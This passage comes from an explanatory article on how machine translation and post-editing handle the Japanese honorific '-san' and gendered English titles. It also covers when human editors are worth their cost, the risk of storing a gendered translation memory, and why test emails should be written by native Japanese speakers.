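The prompt may be partly to blame, since it suggests forms with a slash, such as *bienvenidos/as* ("welcome" for men and women), and later tells the model to replace slashes. The percentages cover only the segments that began with an error, so they don't show how often the models made one of the 60 good segments worse. Both models are now old, and newer ones would probably do better.

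Restoring "-san" should again be easier than finding neutral wording in Spanish, but the second model needs both the Japanese and the staff record. If it receives only the English, nothing in the text indicates that "Mr. Tanaka" may need changing. No later trial appears to give error rates or costs for automatic post-editing of titles translated from Japanese.

### The human editor

A human editor can notice that nothing supports "he", look Tanaka up or write to Suzuki, and correct the whole passage at once:

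"Hi Pat, I've had a lot of questions from Tanaka-san about the quotation from Aoki Trading. She'll be off next week because her mother is going into hospital. Please give my regards to everyone."

This works only if the editor has access to the records or to someone who knows Tanaka. A freelancer with neither can't determine Tanaka's gender any better than the software can, though a careful one will at least avoid the pronoun. In the trials by Savoldi and colleagues, professionals took about twice as long to make corrections into the feminine, so it makes sense to reserve editors for text that customers or many colleagues will read, and to rely on the glossary and the automatic check for routine messages.

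Translation companies also store corrections for reuse. RWS's *Managing gender bias in machine translation* (2021) describes a software feature that lets users suggest a better translation. Once an administrator approves it, the software uses it whenever the same sentence recurs. This is useful for standard phrases but risky for sentences about people. 田中さんは明日来ます ("Tanaka-san is coming tomorrow") could refer to a woman this month and a man next month, and a stored "Ms. Tanaka" would then misgender him. Stored translations should use "Tanaka-san" unless the sentence itself shows who is meant.

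### Text written by Japanese speakers

All these stages depend on someone knowing how Japanese colleagues write. A company that tests its system on English emails translated into Japanese will probably see too few dropped subjects and too few suppliers called 青木商事さん. *Coimagining the Future of Voice Assistants with Cultural Sensitivity* makes a related argument for collecting text from native speakers as well as translating existing collections. Its example is MASSIVE, a collection of voice-assistant requests that Amazon had people translate from English into many languages. Earlier research had found implicit gender bias in the English, and nobody knew whether the translations had kept it.

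The researchers' alternative was the 282 dialogues that participants in their study wrote in their own languages. The researchers did not train a translation system on them, so the study supports the idea that people in the two countries write different things, but not that such data would reduce errors with "Mr."

Native writing is also skewed by who writes it. Of the 71 Japanese participants, 44 were men, 51 were at least 45 years old, and none was under 25. A company that collected email only from its senior managers might have a similar imbalance, and so a narrow range of politeness.

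A few hundred real emails would be a good start for testing how -san is translated, provided that the writers agree and the company removes private details. Bilingual employees who know the people mentioned could write the English versions and note which titles and pronouns a translator could infer from the Japanese alone. The company could use these pairs to test a new glossary entry or instruction before using it on live correspondence. The English versions are needed because the Japanese text contains 田中さん but not how Tanaka would want to be referred to in English.
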